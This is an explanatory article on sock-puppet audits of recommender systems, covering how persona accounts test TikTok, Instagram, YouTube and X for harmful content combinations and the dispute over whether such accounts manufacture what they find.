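# Sock-Puppet Audits for Harmful Combinations in Personalized AI Systems

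## What a sock-puppet audit is and what makes a combination harmful

A sock-puppet audit tests a personalized online service from the outside. Researchers open accounts, have each one behave like a chosen kind of user, and record what the service shows it. "Sock puppet" is internet slang for a false identity that someone else operates; "persona account" is a more descriptive term. Academics and journalists have run these audits on social media feeds, video sites, news sites and music services, mostly because the companies that run these services rarely let outsiders see the software or usage records.

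Some of the harms that auditors look for come from a single item, such as a video that gives instructions for self-harm, which is dangerous whoever watches it. Other harms depend on what an item is combined with. A dieting video may be harmless to most viewers but do damage when it is the fortieth in a row, when the viewer has an eating disorder, or when a weight-loss ad appears directly beneath it. Researchers disagree about whether auditors can reliably find this kind of harm with persona accounts.

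### How personalization works

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) starts from the broad definition of a recommender system in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms. The definition covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or to determine the order and prominence of that information, including search results.

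In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write such a system as a rule with two inputs. The first, *S*, is the user's signals, which are attributes the platform can see or infer, such as stated age, gender or location. The second, *H*, is the history of everything the platform has shown the user and what the user did each time. The rule uses *S* and *H* to assign a probability to every item the platform could show next. After the user likes an item or scrolls past it, the platform adds the item and the response to *H* before drawing the next one. For example, if a new account watches a video about running to the end, that changes the probabilities for the next video.

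The buttons a platform offers determine what counts as a response. Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and later weighted them five times as heavily as a like, according to Meßmer and Degeling. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent material, and Facebook eventually reversed it.

The loop makes these systems hard to test. An auditor can test an ordinary classifier on a fixed list of inputs, but a personalized feed's input is a whole trajectory, which the feed itself partly produced. No one can repeat an experiment exactly on the same account either, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out, because the first run is already in the account's history. Auditors work around this by running several accounts side by side.

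### The kinds of outside audit

The word "audit" here comes more from social science than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under a name such as Emily and one under a name such as Lakisha, and counted the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way and sketched five designs. It also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of them individually important, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one named company.

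The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six designs instead of five because it splits one in two, treating access through an API (an interface that lets outside programs request data) as a separate method.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code or a plain description of it | Learning what the designers told the system to optimize | Behaviour depends on user data as well as code |
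| User survey | Asks users what they have seen | A rough picture of problems worth following up | Faulty memory and pressure to give the expected answer |
| Scraping audit | Runs a program that collects pages | Describing what is on the platform | Usually imitates no user; breaks when the layout changes |
| API audit | Requests data through the platform's interface | Large collections with less effort | The platform decides what the interface returns |
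| Sock-puppet audit | Operates accounts that imitate chosen users | Comparing what different profiles receive | The accounts are stand-ins for people |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people who record what they see | Observing real experience | Causes are hard to isolate, and volunteers may be unusual |

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, say that sock puppets add controlled impersonation to plain scraping. The researcher can change one characteristic of a user and hold the rest constant, which brings the method close to an experiment. Sock puppets can also stand in for people who would be hard to recruit, and Sandvig and colleagues give HIV status, sexual orientation and poverty as examples of relevant characteristics. They still preferred the crowdsourced design, mainly because they expected American computer-misuse law to make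 sock puppets unworkable. The Ada Lovelace Institute also ranks crowdsourced evidence higher on real user experience, reasoning that a programmed account is "at best" a proxy for anyone's activity.

### One audit from start to finish

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may not show a user advertising based on profiling when it knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok complied.

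The team first created accounts in pairs. One account in each pair gave its user's age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21, and both had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The team kept the age gap small so that differences in the feeds would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes. The only sign of age that TikTok received was the date of birth given at registration. The team routed all traffic through German internet addresses to bring the accounts under EU law.

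In the next phase, seeding, each account gave the system behaviour it could use to personalize recommendations. For one day, the account searched for terms from its assigned topic. The language model GPT-4.1 read the title and description of each result and judged whether the video fitted the topic. If it did, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Seeding stopped once the account had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51 candidates.

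For ten days in December 2025, the accounts then used the "For You" feed for an hour a day, with both accounts in a pair active at the same time. They watched and liked videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest. The software logged every video, including skipped ones, because the study examined what TikTok offered rather than what the accounts chose.

A second model labelled the logged videos, using three frames from each to sort it into one of four classes: formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show; disclosed ads, where the creator has switched on a label such as "Paid partnership"; undisclosed ads; and everything else. Two of the researchers independently checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on 90.3% and 88.5% of them. The team dropped the politics pair because both of its feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics, which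 the model and the human annotators found hard to label. TikTok had shown the remaining six accounts 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained advertising.

Finally, the researchers compared accounts by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share of ads on that topic among those shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. In a hypothetical case where 60% of the beauty account's ads were about beauty and 20% of the other accounts' ads were, the "profiling effect" would be 40 percentage points. They subtracted the second share because TikTok shows a lot of beauty ads regardless of who is watching.

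The audit found no detectable profiling in formal ads shown to minors. It did find interest-based profiling in the disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to them, which fall outside the law's definition of advertising. This profiling was five to eight times as strong as in formal ads shown to adults. However, the audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure how much the ads shown to two identical accounts would have differed.

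Other audits vary these steps, partly because seeding can fail. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan videos, but their feeds did not become meaningfully partisan. The researchers added a check: after training, they examined roughly 60 recommendations per account, retrained the accounts that failed, and excluded those that failed again. This is sensible, but it means the final results describe only accounts to which TikTok had visibly responded. On YouTube, *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) trained accounts on 32 videos and found that the video from which it started collecting recommendations mattered more than the 32 before it. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account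 only once to keep one run from affecting the next. It also logged recommendations in four places: the homepage, the search results, the sidebar and the video that plays automatically next.

The other big choice is who decides what the account does. Solarova and colleagues used scripted accounts, which follow a fixed rule, although a language model judged whether the rule applied. In an LLM-driven account, the model chooses the action. Morosini and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of a person, showed it posts on X one at a time, and had it choose whether to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or move on. They ran 1,120 such accounts in November 2024, 80 for each of 14 personas. Every account within a persona had the same description and so the same behaviour, but 20 presented a different age to the platform, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. The remaining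 20 were controls, identical to the others except for the factor under test. Separating behaviour from the details given to the platform is close to impossible with human volunteers, since a 60-year-old who tells the platform she is 25 will still browse as she usually does.

### What makes a combination harmful

A harmful combination is a set of items, or an item and a user, whose joint harm exceeds the harm the parts would do separately. Section 234 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 already defines harm to include cumulative harm, which can arise when a person encounters one kind of content repeatedly or "in combination with content of a different kind". The section expressly covers encounters that result from a service's algorithms. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025), the regulator's guide to the risks for children, uses the phrase "harmful combinations of content".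 The combinations Ofcom describes all contain at least one part that already belongs to a harmful category, such as eating disorder content. The definition used here also includes combinations in which every part would pass inspection on its own.

Three kinds are worth keeping apart, since they call for different evidence.

**Content matched to a vulnerable user.** In this kind of combination, the harm depends on both the content and the person who sees it. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) described an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner, of teenagers surveyed during the 2023–24 school year. According to 段智恆's Chinese-language summary for the news site cnyes, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with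 3.3% for the others. The posts did not break Instagram's rules. Meta's researchers stressed that this was a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have gone looking for such posts. The study therefore shows that vulnerable teenagers saw more of this content, but not whether Instagram or their own searching caused it. Meta could also ask its users how they felt, whereas an outside auditor with a persona account has to guess how a vulnerable teenager would behave and act that out.

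**Items that do harm by accumulating.** In interviews for Revealing Reality's *Research into risk factors that may lead children to harm online*, children tended to recall a single shocking video. The researchers judged that harm from such videos usually passed fairly quickly, and that more serious damage followed cumulative exposure, for instance to a feed full of body-focused posts, much of it within the platforms' guidelines. The interviews do not settle whether forty posts do more than forty times the harm of one, because small harms that simply add up would look much the same in an interview. Moderators face a similar problem either way, because a rule applied to one post at a time will let all forty through.

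An **ad-recommendation pairing** is an ad and a piece of recommended content that appear next to each other or within a stated distance in a feed. One system may rank the content while a separate one selects the ads, and neither necessarily uses the other's output. Solarova and colleagues found ads that matched users' interests, which makes pairings on the same theme more likely, but they did not measure which ads appeared next to which content.

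Harmful combinations don't always depend on personalization. An online shop might automatically suggest the same risky pair of products to every customer who views either one. Anyone with a web browser could find that combination in a minute, so a persona account with a careful backstory would add nothing. Such an account becomes useful when the combination appears only after a particular history, or only for a user with particular signals.

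For example, suppose somebody has rated the harm of a user's week based on two yes-or-no facts: whether the feed was heavy with dieting videos, and whether a weight-loss ad appeared in it. The ratings for the four combinations are invented.

| | No weight-loss ad | Weight-loss ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary feed** | 0 | 1 |
| **Feed heavy with dieting videos** | 1 | 5 |

If the two harms merely added up, the bottom right cell would hold a 2. It holds a 5. The excess, which statisticians call the interaction, is

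5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

A reviewer who looks only at the ad rates the harm 1, as does a reviewer who looks only at the feed. If the threshold for action is 2, neither acts, and neither review covers the 3 points that come from the interaction. This calculation assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If they only rank the four cases from mild to severe, relabeling the 5 as a 2 would preserve the order but reduce the interaction to zero.

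Personalization determines which users land in which cell. Suppose 10% of users have the dieting feed and 10% get the ad. If the two are independent, 1% of users get both, 9% get only the feed and 9% get only the ad, for an average harm of 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.23 per user. If the platform instead sends the ad to exactly the people who have the feed, 10% of users are in the worst cell and the average rises to 0.50. The items and the number of people who get each are the same in both cases, so a platform-wide count of ads and videos would be the same too.

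A persona account can be set up to match that worst cell and record what the system shows it. The value of such records has been disputed at least since July 2021, when, according to AlgorithmWatch, the Wall Street Journal programmed one of its TikTok bots to linger on sad videos and its feed became overwhelmingly depressing in under 30 minutes. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such rabbit hole. One view is that persona accounts find harms that other methods miss, because only a controlled history can reveal a combination that depends on history. Another is that they create the harms they find, because a program that watches every sad video to the end trains the feed in a way that hardly any person would. A third is that they show what a system can do to a user but not how often it does so, since only the platforms know enough about their users to build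 a representative sample.

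## The case that persona accounts find harms other methods miss

The journalists, campaigners and academics who run persona accounts argue that other methods leave out the information that would reveal a harmful combination. Moderators judge posts one at a time and don't see what a user watched before or after. Platforms publish statistics averaged over all users, which hides small groups with unusual feeds. If a persona account imitates one user well for a few hours or weeks, it should receive the sequence of posts that user would get.

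### What moderators and averages leave out

Platforms write their moderation rules for a general audience. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) points out that a post can comply with those rules and still be risky for someone with an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. A moderator who doesn't know who is watching can't take that into account. Moderators also tend to act late. The paper cites research in which more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the content was created, when many of its eventual viewers had probably already seen it.

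Averages cause a different problem. Meta publishes quarterly figures on the prevalence of content it doesn't want on its platforms, and in 2023 Samantha Stetson, one of its vice presidents, said that prevalence "remains very low", according to MediaPost's *Instagram Places Ads Alongside Child-Sexualizing Reels Targeting Teen Influencer Followers*. Such a figure can be accurate while some users have terrible feeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of the videos shown to one user in a thousand break the rules, and that for everyone else the share is one in ten thousand. If all users watch equally many videos, the prevalence across the platform is

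0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00035,

or 3.5 videos in every 10,000. About 71% of the rule-breaking views in this example happen to the one user in a thousand. On a platform with a billion users, that group contains a million people.

The company could find this group in its own records by looking at the worst feeds instead of the average one. Outsiders don't have those records. They can ask users to donate their data, but some of the people whose feeds matter most, such as adults with a sexual interest in children, are the least likely to give researchers a log of what Instagram shows them.

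### Adults who follow children on Instagram

In 2023, The Wall Street Journal tried to find out what Instagram shows adults who follow children's accounts. Its article, also published by Fox Business as *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*, concerned Reels, a stream of short videos that come mostly from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The reporters had noticed many adult men among the followers of young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teen and preteen influencers. Many of the accounts following these children had also shown interest in sexual content about both children and adults.

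The reporters set up test accounts as adults on newly purchased devices, though MediaPost mistakenly described them as accounts of younger users. At first, the accounts followed only the young influencers. Instagram began to recommend risqué footage of children and overtly sexual videos of adults, with ads for major brands in between. The accounts then also followed some of the users who followed those children. The recommendations became more disturbing, mixing adult pornography with material that sexualized children, and the ads continued.

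The advertisers included Disney, Walmart, Pizza Hut, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, the telehealth company Hims, and the Journal itself. Ads for Meta's own WhatsApp and Ray-Ban Stories glasses appeared next to adult pornography. Most brand-name retailers require platforms to keep their ads away from sexual content. In response, Match stopped all advertising on Reels, and Bumble suspended its ads across Meta's platforms. The accounts also regularly received ads for sexual services and for AI chatbots built for cybersex, which Meta's rules are supposed to prohibit. The Journal took these ads as a sign that Meta was targeting some marketing at users interested in sex.

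The Canadian Centre for Child Protection separately ran similar tests and got similar results. It also found that Instagram was regularly recommending images of clothed children who appear in a US database of confirmed child abuse material. According to the Centre, abusers often use such images to advertise illegal content elsewhere. The Journal told Meta about its results in August 2023, and both organizations kept finding the same kinds of recommendations in the following months. The Centre said Instagram was still steadily recommending sexualized content involving adults and children as of mid-November.

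These tests found a harmful combination as well as harmful single items. Pornography and child-sexualizing videos are objectionable in any feed. But a girl's gymnastics video may be harmless when her friends watch it, and a moderator who reviewed it alone would have no reason to remove it. It becomes harmful when Instagram recommends it to adult strangers in a stream of sexual material. The ads form a second combination, which mainly harms the advertiser. A supermarket's commercial and an explicit video damage the brand only when they appear together. Lianna McDonald, the Centre's executive director, also objected that ads from major companies were subsidizing the exploitation.

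According to two former employees, Meta's safety staff anticipated the first combination, warning shortly before Reels launched in 2020 that the product would chain together videos of children and inappropriate content. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, said the staff recommended that Meta either improve its detection or stop recommending any videos of children, and that Meta did neither at the time. Stetson disputed that Meta had neglected child safety before the launch and said the company had tested Reels for nearly a year with strong safeguards.

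Meta called the test a "manufactured experience". That objection is weaker for the first step than for the second. In the first step, the reporters' accounts followed only young athletes and influencers, and Instagram added the sexual content. Experts on recommendation systems told the Journal that Meta's tracking had detected that some people who follow preteen girls will engage with videos that sexualize children. "Niche content provides a much stronger signal than general interest content," said Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In the second step, the accounts followed people who had already shown an interest in sexual content, so the reporters' choices caused more of the change.

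The Journal reported examples rather than counts and described no control accounts. An account that followed adult gymnasts might have received some of the same sexual content, and comparing the two would have shown how much of the result depended on following children.

### How a teenager's feed narrows

Looksmaxxing is an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes through severe dieting, unregulated drugs or deliberate injury. In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published *The Looks Trap*, a test of how TikTok treats boys anxious about their bodies.

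According to Faisal's *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (2026), the group opened six accounts registered to 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. It observed the "For You" feed over two hours of scrolling and analysed 6,781 recommended posts. That averages about 1,130 posts per account, or one roughly every six seconds if every account scrolled for the full two hours. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) lists the four kinds of video the accounts paused on and liked: ordinary workouts and supplements, general looksmaxxing, clearly harmful practices such as starvation diets, and suicide and self-harm.

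*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for the study, reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide and self-harm content within five. The other accounts may have taken longer. By the second hour, Faisal reports, seven in ten recommended posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing. One in four broke TikTok's own safety rules, or about one violation every 29 seconds. Recommendations of suicide and self-harm content were 19 times as frequent as in the first hour. Five of the six accounts received at least one such post, and three ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole.

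Many of these posts were harmful on their own, and TikTok could have removed every post that broke its rules without knowing anything about the viewer. The evidence for a combination comes from the posts that broke no rule. Even if all the rule-breaking posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, 70 − 25 = 45% of the posts in the second hour were about those topics and broke no rule. A persona account that records the whole session can show this build-up, which a list of violations would miss. But the group measured TikTok's recommendations and didn't observe real boys' reactions, so it showed that the posts accumulated but not that the accumulation did extra harm.

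The 19-fold rise is harder to interpret, because it came after the researchers had simulated worsening body anxiety. Pixel Magazine attributes it to accounts that had engaged with suicide and self-harm content, so the figure partly measures TikTok giving the accounts more of what they had liked. The first self-harm video is more informative, because if the accounts liked only what the feed offered them, TikTok must have recommended it before any account had liked one. TikTok replied that the experiment involved only six accounts and didn't reflect how real teenagers typically use the app.

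The Center for Countering Digital Hate had run a similar test four years earlier. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), its researchers opened accounts at TikTok's minimum age of 13 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They paused briefly on videos about body image and mental health and liked them, and TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes. The group's announcement, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022), describes two new accounts per country and reports harmful content every 39 seconds. That rate isn't comparable with the 29 seconds in *The Looks Trap*, because the later figure counts only violations of TikTok's rules in the second hour.

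The Independent's *TikTok's 'thermonuclear' algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users* reports that some usernames in the earlier test referred to weight loss. Such names are useful because TikTok can read them before an account has watched anything. A researcher could give them to only some of a set of otherwise identical accounts and see whether TikTok sends different content to users who appear vulnerable.

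### Testing safeguards and remedies

Test accounts can also show whether a platform's protections work as the company says. *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (Matsumoto, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 child-safety features on four platforms. More than half weren't working, as Duffy reported that June in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (2026). Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, discussed the work in the Children and Screens podcast episode *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, along with why current moderation filters fail to block harmful posts before young users see them and why children should still register with their real age even though the protections for teen accounts are imperfect.

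A test like this doesn't need a realistic persona. If a company promises that a filter hides certain posts from children, and a child's account with the filter on still receives them, the filter has failed however unusual the account's behaviour is. This result shows that a feature is broken and that single items get past it, but it doesn't show a harmful combination. A feed could be harmful as a whole even if every item in it passed every filter.

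Li and colleagues instead used persona accounts to compare remedies. Their YouTube experiment, from around May 2025, tested two changes that software on the user's device could make without YouTube's cooperation. Both relied on a classifier that estimated from a video's title and description how likely it was to be harmful. Downranking moved the highest-scoring videos to the bottom of the recommendation list. Replacement swapped each video labelled harmful for a randomly chosen harmless one.

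Each account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the group, 0%, 25% or 50% of these were harmful. In each of the next 30 rounds, YouTube recommended videos, the software applied downranking, replacement or neither, and the account picked a video at random, favoring those near the top. That video joined the account's history and influenced the next round. The researchers ran the experiment separately on YouTube's homepage and on "Up Next", the queue of videos related to the one playing. This gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions, with 1,000 accounts in each.

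The main measure was the share of harmful videos in a list of recommendations *R*:

HE(*R*) = (number of harmful videos in *R*) ÷ (number of videos in *R*).

The researchers calculated this from YouTube's original list, before the software changed it, so a fall meant that YouTube itself had started to recommend a smaller share of harmful material. The table shows the percentage-point change in the homepage share from the start to the end of the 30 rounds. The replacement figures follow from the differences Li and colleagues report between the two remedies.

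| Harmful share of training videos | No remedy | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Downranking did better than replacement in all three groups, even though replacement removed every video the classifier had flagged. Li and colleagues suggest that the random substitutes added noise and disrupted the recommendations. With downranking, the accounts mostly picked harmless videos that YouTube had already chosen for them, which may have given YouTube clearer evidence of what to recommend. In Up Next, neither remedy significantly changed the share of harmful recommendations between the first and last rounds, partly because there was little to reduce. Without a remedy, 0.93% of Up Next recommendations were harmful at the end, compared with 8.48% on the homepage.

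This experiment would be very hard to run with people, because the researchers would have to assign each volunteer a viewing history. Its main weakness is that the same classifier decided which videos to push down and then measured the result, so it would miss a harmful video with an innocent title both times. The overall effect was also modest. Across both parts of YouTube, the final share of harmful recommendations was 4.16% with a remedy and 4.70% without one, and neither remedy had a statistically significant effect on physical, sexual or hateful content taken separately.

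The researchers counted harm one video at a time, labeling each as harmful or harmless, so the fortieth dieting video would add as much to the total as the first. They also measured cumulative exposure over the 30 rounds, but only by pooling the same labels. Detecting harmful combinations would require a classifier that scored sequences, or that scored a video differently depending on who was watching.

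### Whether the accounts resemble users and the system is responsible

Evidence from persona accounts supports this position only if the accounts resemble real at-risk users and the effect comes from the system rather than the researcher.

How closely a persona account must resemble a real user depends on the claim. The first step of the Journal's test required only that some adults follow young gymnasts and influencers, and the reporters had already seen that many do. *The Looks Trap* required a boy who moves to a new post every six seconds for two hours and likes self-harm videos along the way. Such boys may exist, but the accounts alone can't show that they do.

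The Centre for Young Lives usefully combined alias accounts with evidence from real people in its study of looksmaxxing. Kids and Youth reports that the centre's researchers ran accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy, held group discussions with 33 boys and young men aged 13 to 18, interviewed 11 experts, and surveyed young people anonymously. Boys in a discussion can tell researchers whether an account's feed looks like their own, but they are less reliable on whether they would have paused on the same videos, since few people remember what made them stop scrolling. The study is part of a campaign called "Big Tech's Little Victims", so it didn't start from a neutral position.

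The best evidence that the system is responsible comes from Li and colleagues' accounts trained without harmful videos. These accounts chose videos by their place in the list, with no preference for harmful ones, yet without a remedy the harmful share of their homepage recommendations rose by 2.5 percentage points. The share fell by 1.7 points for accounts whose training had been half harmful, which suggests that the feeds may have been drifting toward a common mix once all the accounts chose by the same rule. If so, YouTube was introducing harmful videos to accounts trained without them but wasn't raising the harmful share for every account.

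The campaigners' tests would be stronger with a control account. The audit of TikTok ads shown to minors ran an adult account alongside each minor's as a control. All six accounts in *The Looks Trap* acted out the same anxiety. A seventh, registered to a 13-year-old who liked only football videos, would have given some indication of how much self-harm content TikTok recommends to boys of that age regardless of what they watch.

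## The case that persona accounts manufacture what they find

Platforms often respond to persona audits by saying that no ordinary user behaves like the researchers' account. X, formerly Twitter, made this argument in unusual detail when it sued Media Matters, a progressive nonprofit that monitors US media, in November 2023.

The lawsuit concerned an article that Eric Hananoki, an investigative reporter at Media Matters, had published four days earlier. *As Musk endorses antisemitic conspiracy theory, X has been placing ads* (Hananoki, 2023) reported that X had been running ads for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and Xfinity next to posts that praised Hitler and the Nazi Party. It included screenshots of six ads alongside at least nine posts. IBM suspended its advertising on X the day the article appeared.

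### What X and Meta objected to

X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) is more specific than most replies to an audit because X could look up the account in its own logs. X alleged that Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old, which bypassed X's ad filter for new users. According to X, the account followed only 30 others, compared with an average of 219 for a typical active user, and all 30 were either fringe figures or big brands. When this didn't place ads beside fringe posts, X alleged, Media Matters scrolled and refreshed the feed until the account was receiving 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. X also alleged that Media Matters published screenshots that left out the surrounding posts and kept the account private so that nobody could see whom it followed.

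According to X, these pairings made up 0.0000009090909 percent of that day's impressions (showings of an ad to a user). The ads from IBM, Oracle and Xfinity's owner, Comcast, appeared next to the posts in question only for the Media Matters account. The Apple ad appeared there for two accounts, at least one of which belonged to Media Matters.

X's public statement added that "these contrived experiences could be applied to any platform" (reproduced in Townhall's *X Is Dropping a 'Thermonuclear Lawsuit' Against Media Matters*, 2023). This is the hardest part of X's case to answer. A platform that serves billions of ads a day will sometimes put one beside something vile, however good its filters are. If a determined researcher could find such a pairing on any platform, finding one on X reveals little about how well X protects advertisers.

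An ad beside a Nazi post damages a brand only if somebody sees the two together. If X's logs are right, hardly anyone did until Media Matters published the screenshots. In that case, the pairings mattered mainly as evidence of what other users might be seeing. No trial has tested X's allegations. In July 2026 the two sides were still disputing what evidence they had to hand over, according to *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026).

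Meta objected that the Wall Street Journal's test of Reels was a "manufactured experience" that didn't represent what billions of users see, Fox Business reported. In the statement quoted in Movieguide's *Instagram Pushing 'Sexual' Content To Young Users, New Report Finds*, a spokesperson said that neither Meta nor the brands wanted such content near ads and that Meta was investing "aggressively" to stop it. Meta also said that Instagram removes or demotes four million suspect videos a month, but that number doesn't show how many remain or who sees them. Meta declined to comment on why its algorithms had combined children, sex and ads in one stream, so its reply addressed how many people get such a feed but not how the feed came about.

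### How Media Matters described its test

Media Matters' *Complaint* (2024), against the attorney general of Texas, says that Hananoki used an existing research account to follow white supremacist content and see which ads X served in response. Media Matters' *Complaint* (2025), against X, adds that he opened the account in July 2020, more than two years before Elon Musk bought the company. This conflicts with X's claim that Media Matters created an account for the purpose, but not with the allegation that the account was over 30 days old.

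Media Matters repeated X's figures for follows and ads in the later complaint but gave none of its own. It maintains that these figures don't matter. In an MSNBC interview that Media Matters (2023) transcribed, its president, Angelo Carusone, said that looking at a feed and refreshing it is simply how people use Twitter, and that the number of refreshes was irrelevant because X had told advertisers it was preventing such pairings. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, had said on CNBC that August that brands "are protected from the risks of being next to that content", referring to posts that are "lawful but awful".

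One example refutes a promise that something never happens, but checking a promise that it rarely happens requires a rate. Yaccarino's words could be read either way. In its complaint, X relied on the weaker reading, saying that 99% of its measured ad placements in 2023 were next to content that met a minimum standard from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry body.

Techdirt's *Media Matters’ Very Strong Response To Elon Musk’s Very Dumb Lawsuit* quotes Media Matters' motion to dismiss the case. The group's lawyers pointed out that X had never accused Hananoki of fabricating the images and that he had made no claim about the overall number of pairings. They also argued that if X's safeguards had worked, nothing the account did could have produced the pairings, because Media Matters had no control over where X placed ads.

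X presented the whole test as a single scheme, but its complaint contains four separate charges: unrepresentative follows, excessive refreshing, selective reporting and an undisclosed method. How much each charge matters depends on what the test is used to claim. One genuine example is enough to show that the pairings can occur, but showing that they are typical of what people see on X would require a representative account and a count of the pairings.

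### Whom the account followed

The account's age is easy to defend. In a court filing that Media Matters quotes, X's Irish subsidiary said that X excludes new accounts from ads as a safety measure. Anyone studying ads on X therefore has to use an older account.

Two journalists who tried to repeat the test may have run into this filter. In *Democrats’ Need To Censor And Spread Disinformation Behind Media War*, Shellenberger and Gutentag (2023) described creating an account and following 11 of the neo-Nazi accounts from Hananoki's article, then increasing the number of extremist accounts to 30. They refreshed X's two main feeds more than ten times and found no ads on the timeline. They reported this as a failure to replicate, but without any ads, their test could not measure how often ads land beside extremist posts.

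Criticism of the choice of follows is fairer, because nobody can infer the ordinary experience of X from an account that follows only extremists and corporations. But the figure of 219 is an average, and a minority of users with thousands of follows could pull it far above the number most people follow. X didn't say how many users follow 30 accounts or fewer. Extremists do have followers, and a researcher has to follow the same accounts to learn which ads those followers see.

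Following the brands is harder to justify. X Corp. said the ads people get relate to topics they have shown interest in, so following IBM may have made an IBM ad more likely. Users who follow both neo-Nazis and a list of major advertisers may be very rare. Media Matters mentions in its description that the account followed extremists, but not that it followed the brands. A second account that followed only the extremists would have shown whether following the brands made a difference.

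In the first step of the Journal's test, Instagram supplied the sexual content. In the Media Matters test, by X's description, Media Matters had chosen the extremist sources itself, and X added only the ad. The Media Matters test is therefore weak evidence about X's recommendations but reasonable evidence about its ad placement.

Some evidence doesn't depend on which accounts a user follows. In *Media Matters chair won't back down about anti-Semitism on X*, Hetzner (2023) reports Carusone's claim that any search for the hashtag #WhiteNationalism would yield similar results. The article also includes a post from a user who searched for a pro-Hitler hashtag and within a minute saw a German government ad beside a post celebrating Hitler. In *People are debunking the bold claims Elon Musk made*, Huggins reports that other users posted screenshots of their own searches. If these posts are genuine,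 ads could appear beside extremist content without a carefully built feed. The posts can't show how often searches produced this result, since people who saw nothing objectionable had less reason to post about it.

### What refreshing changes

Suppose that each ad served to an account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing beside an extremist post, whatever happened with the ads before it. The chance of at least one pairing among *n* ads is then

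1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If 1 in 1,000 ads produces a pairing, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% for 100 ads and about 78% for 1,500. The expected number of pairings rises in proportion to the number of ads, from 0.1 to 1.5. If a typical user sees 100 ads a day, an account that is refreshed until it has seen 1,500 in one day sees as many ads as that user would in 15 days.

Refreshing would manufacture pairings in a stronger sense if it raised the chance that each ad would appear in one. This could happen if, for example, X ran out of ads well suited to the account and fell back on ads with looser restrictions. X could check by comparing how often pairings occurred in the account's first hundred ads and in its last hundred, but it gave no rate per ad in its complaint.

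Even with a constant rate, refreshing can make the result uninformative. X alleged that Media Matters kept refreshing until it got the pairings it wanted. A researcher who does this will eventually find such pairings on any platform where the rate isn't zero. The table compares a platform with the 1 in 1,000 rate to one with a tenth of that rate.

| Ads viewed | Chance of a pairing at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a pairing at 1 in 10,000 |
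|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 14% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | 99% |

After 100 ads, the test is about ten times as likely to find a pairing on the worse platform, so finding one is some evidence of a problem. After 50,000 ads, it will almost certainly find a pairing on both platforms, so X is partly right to complain that the method would work on any platform.

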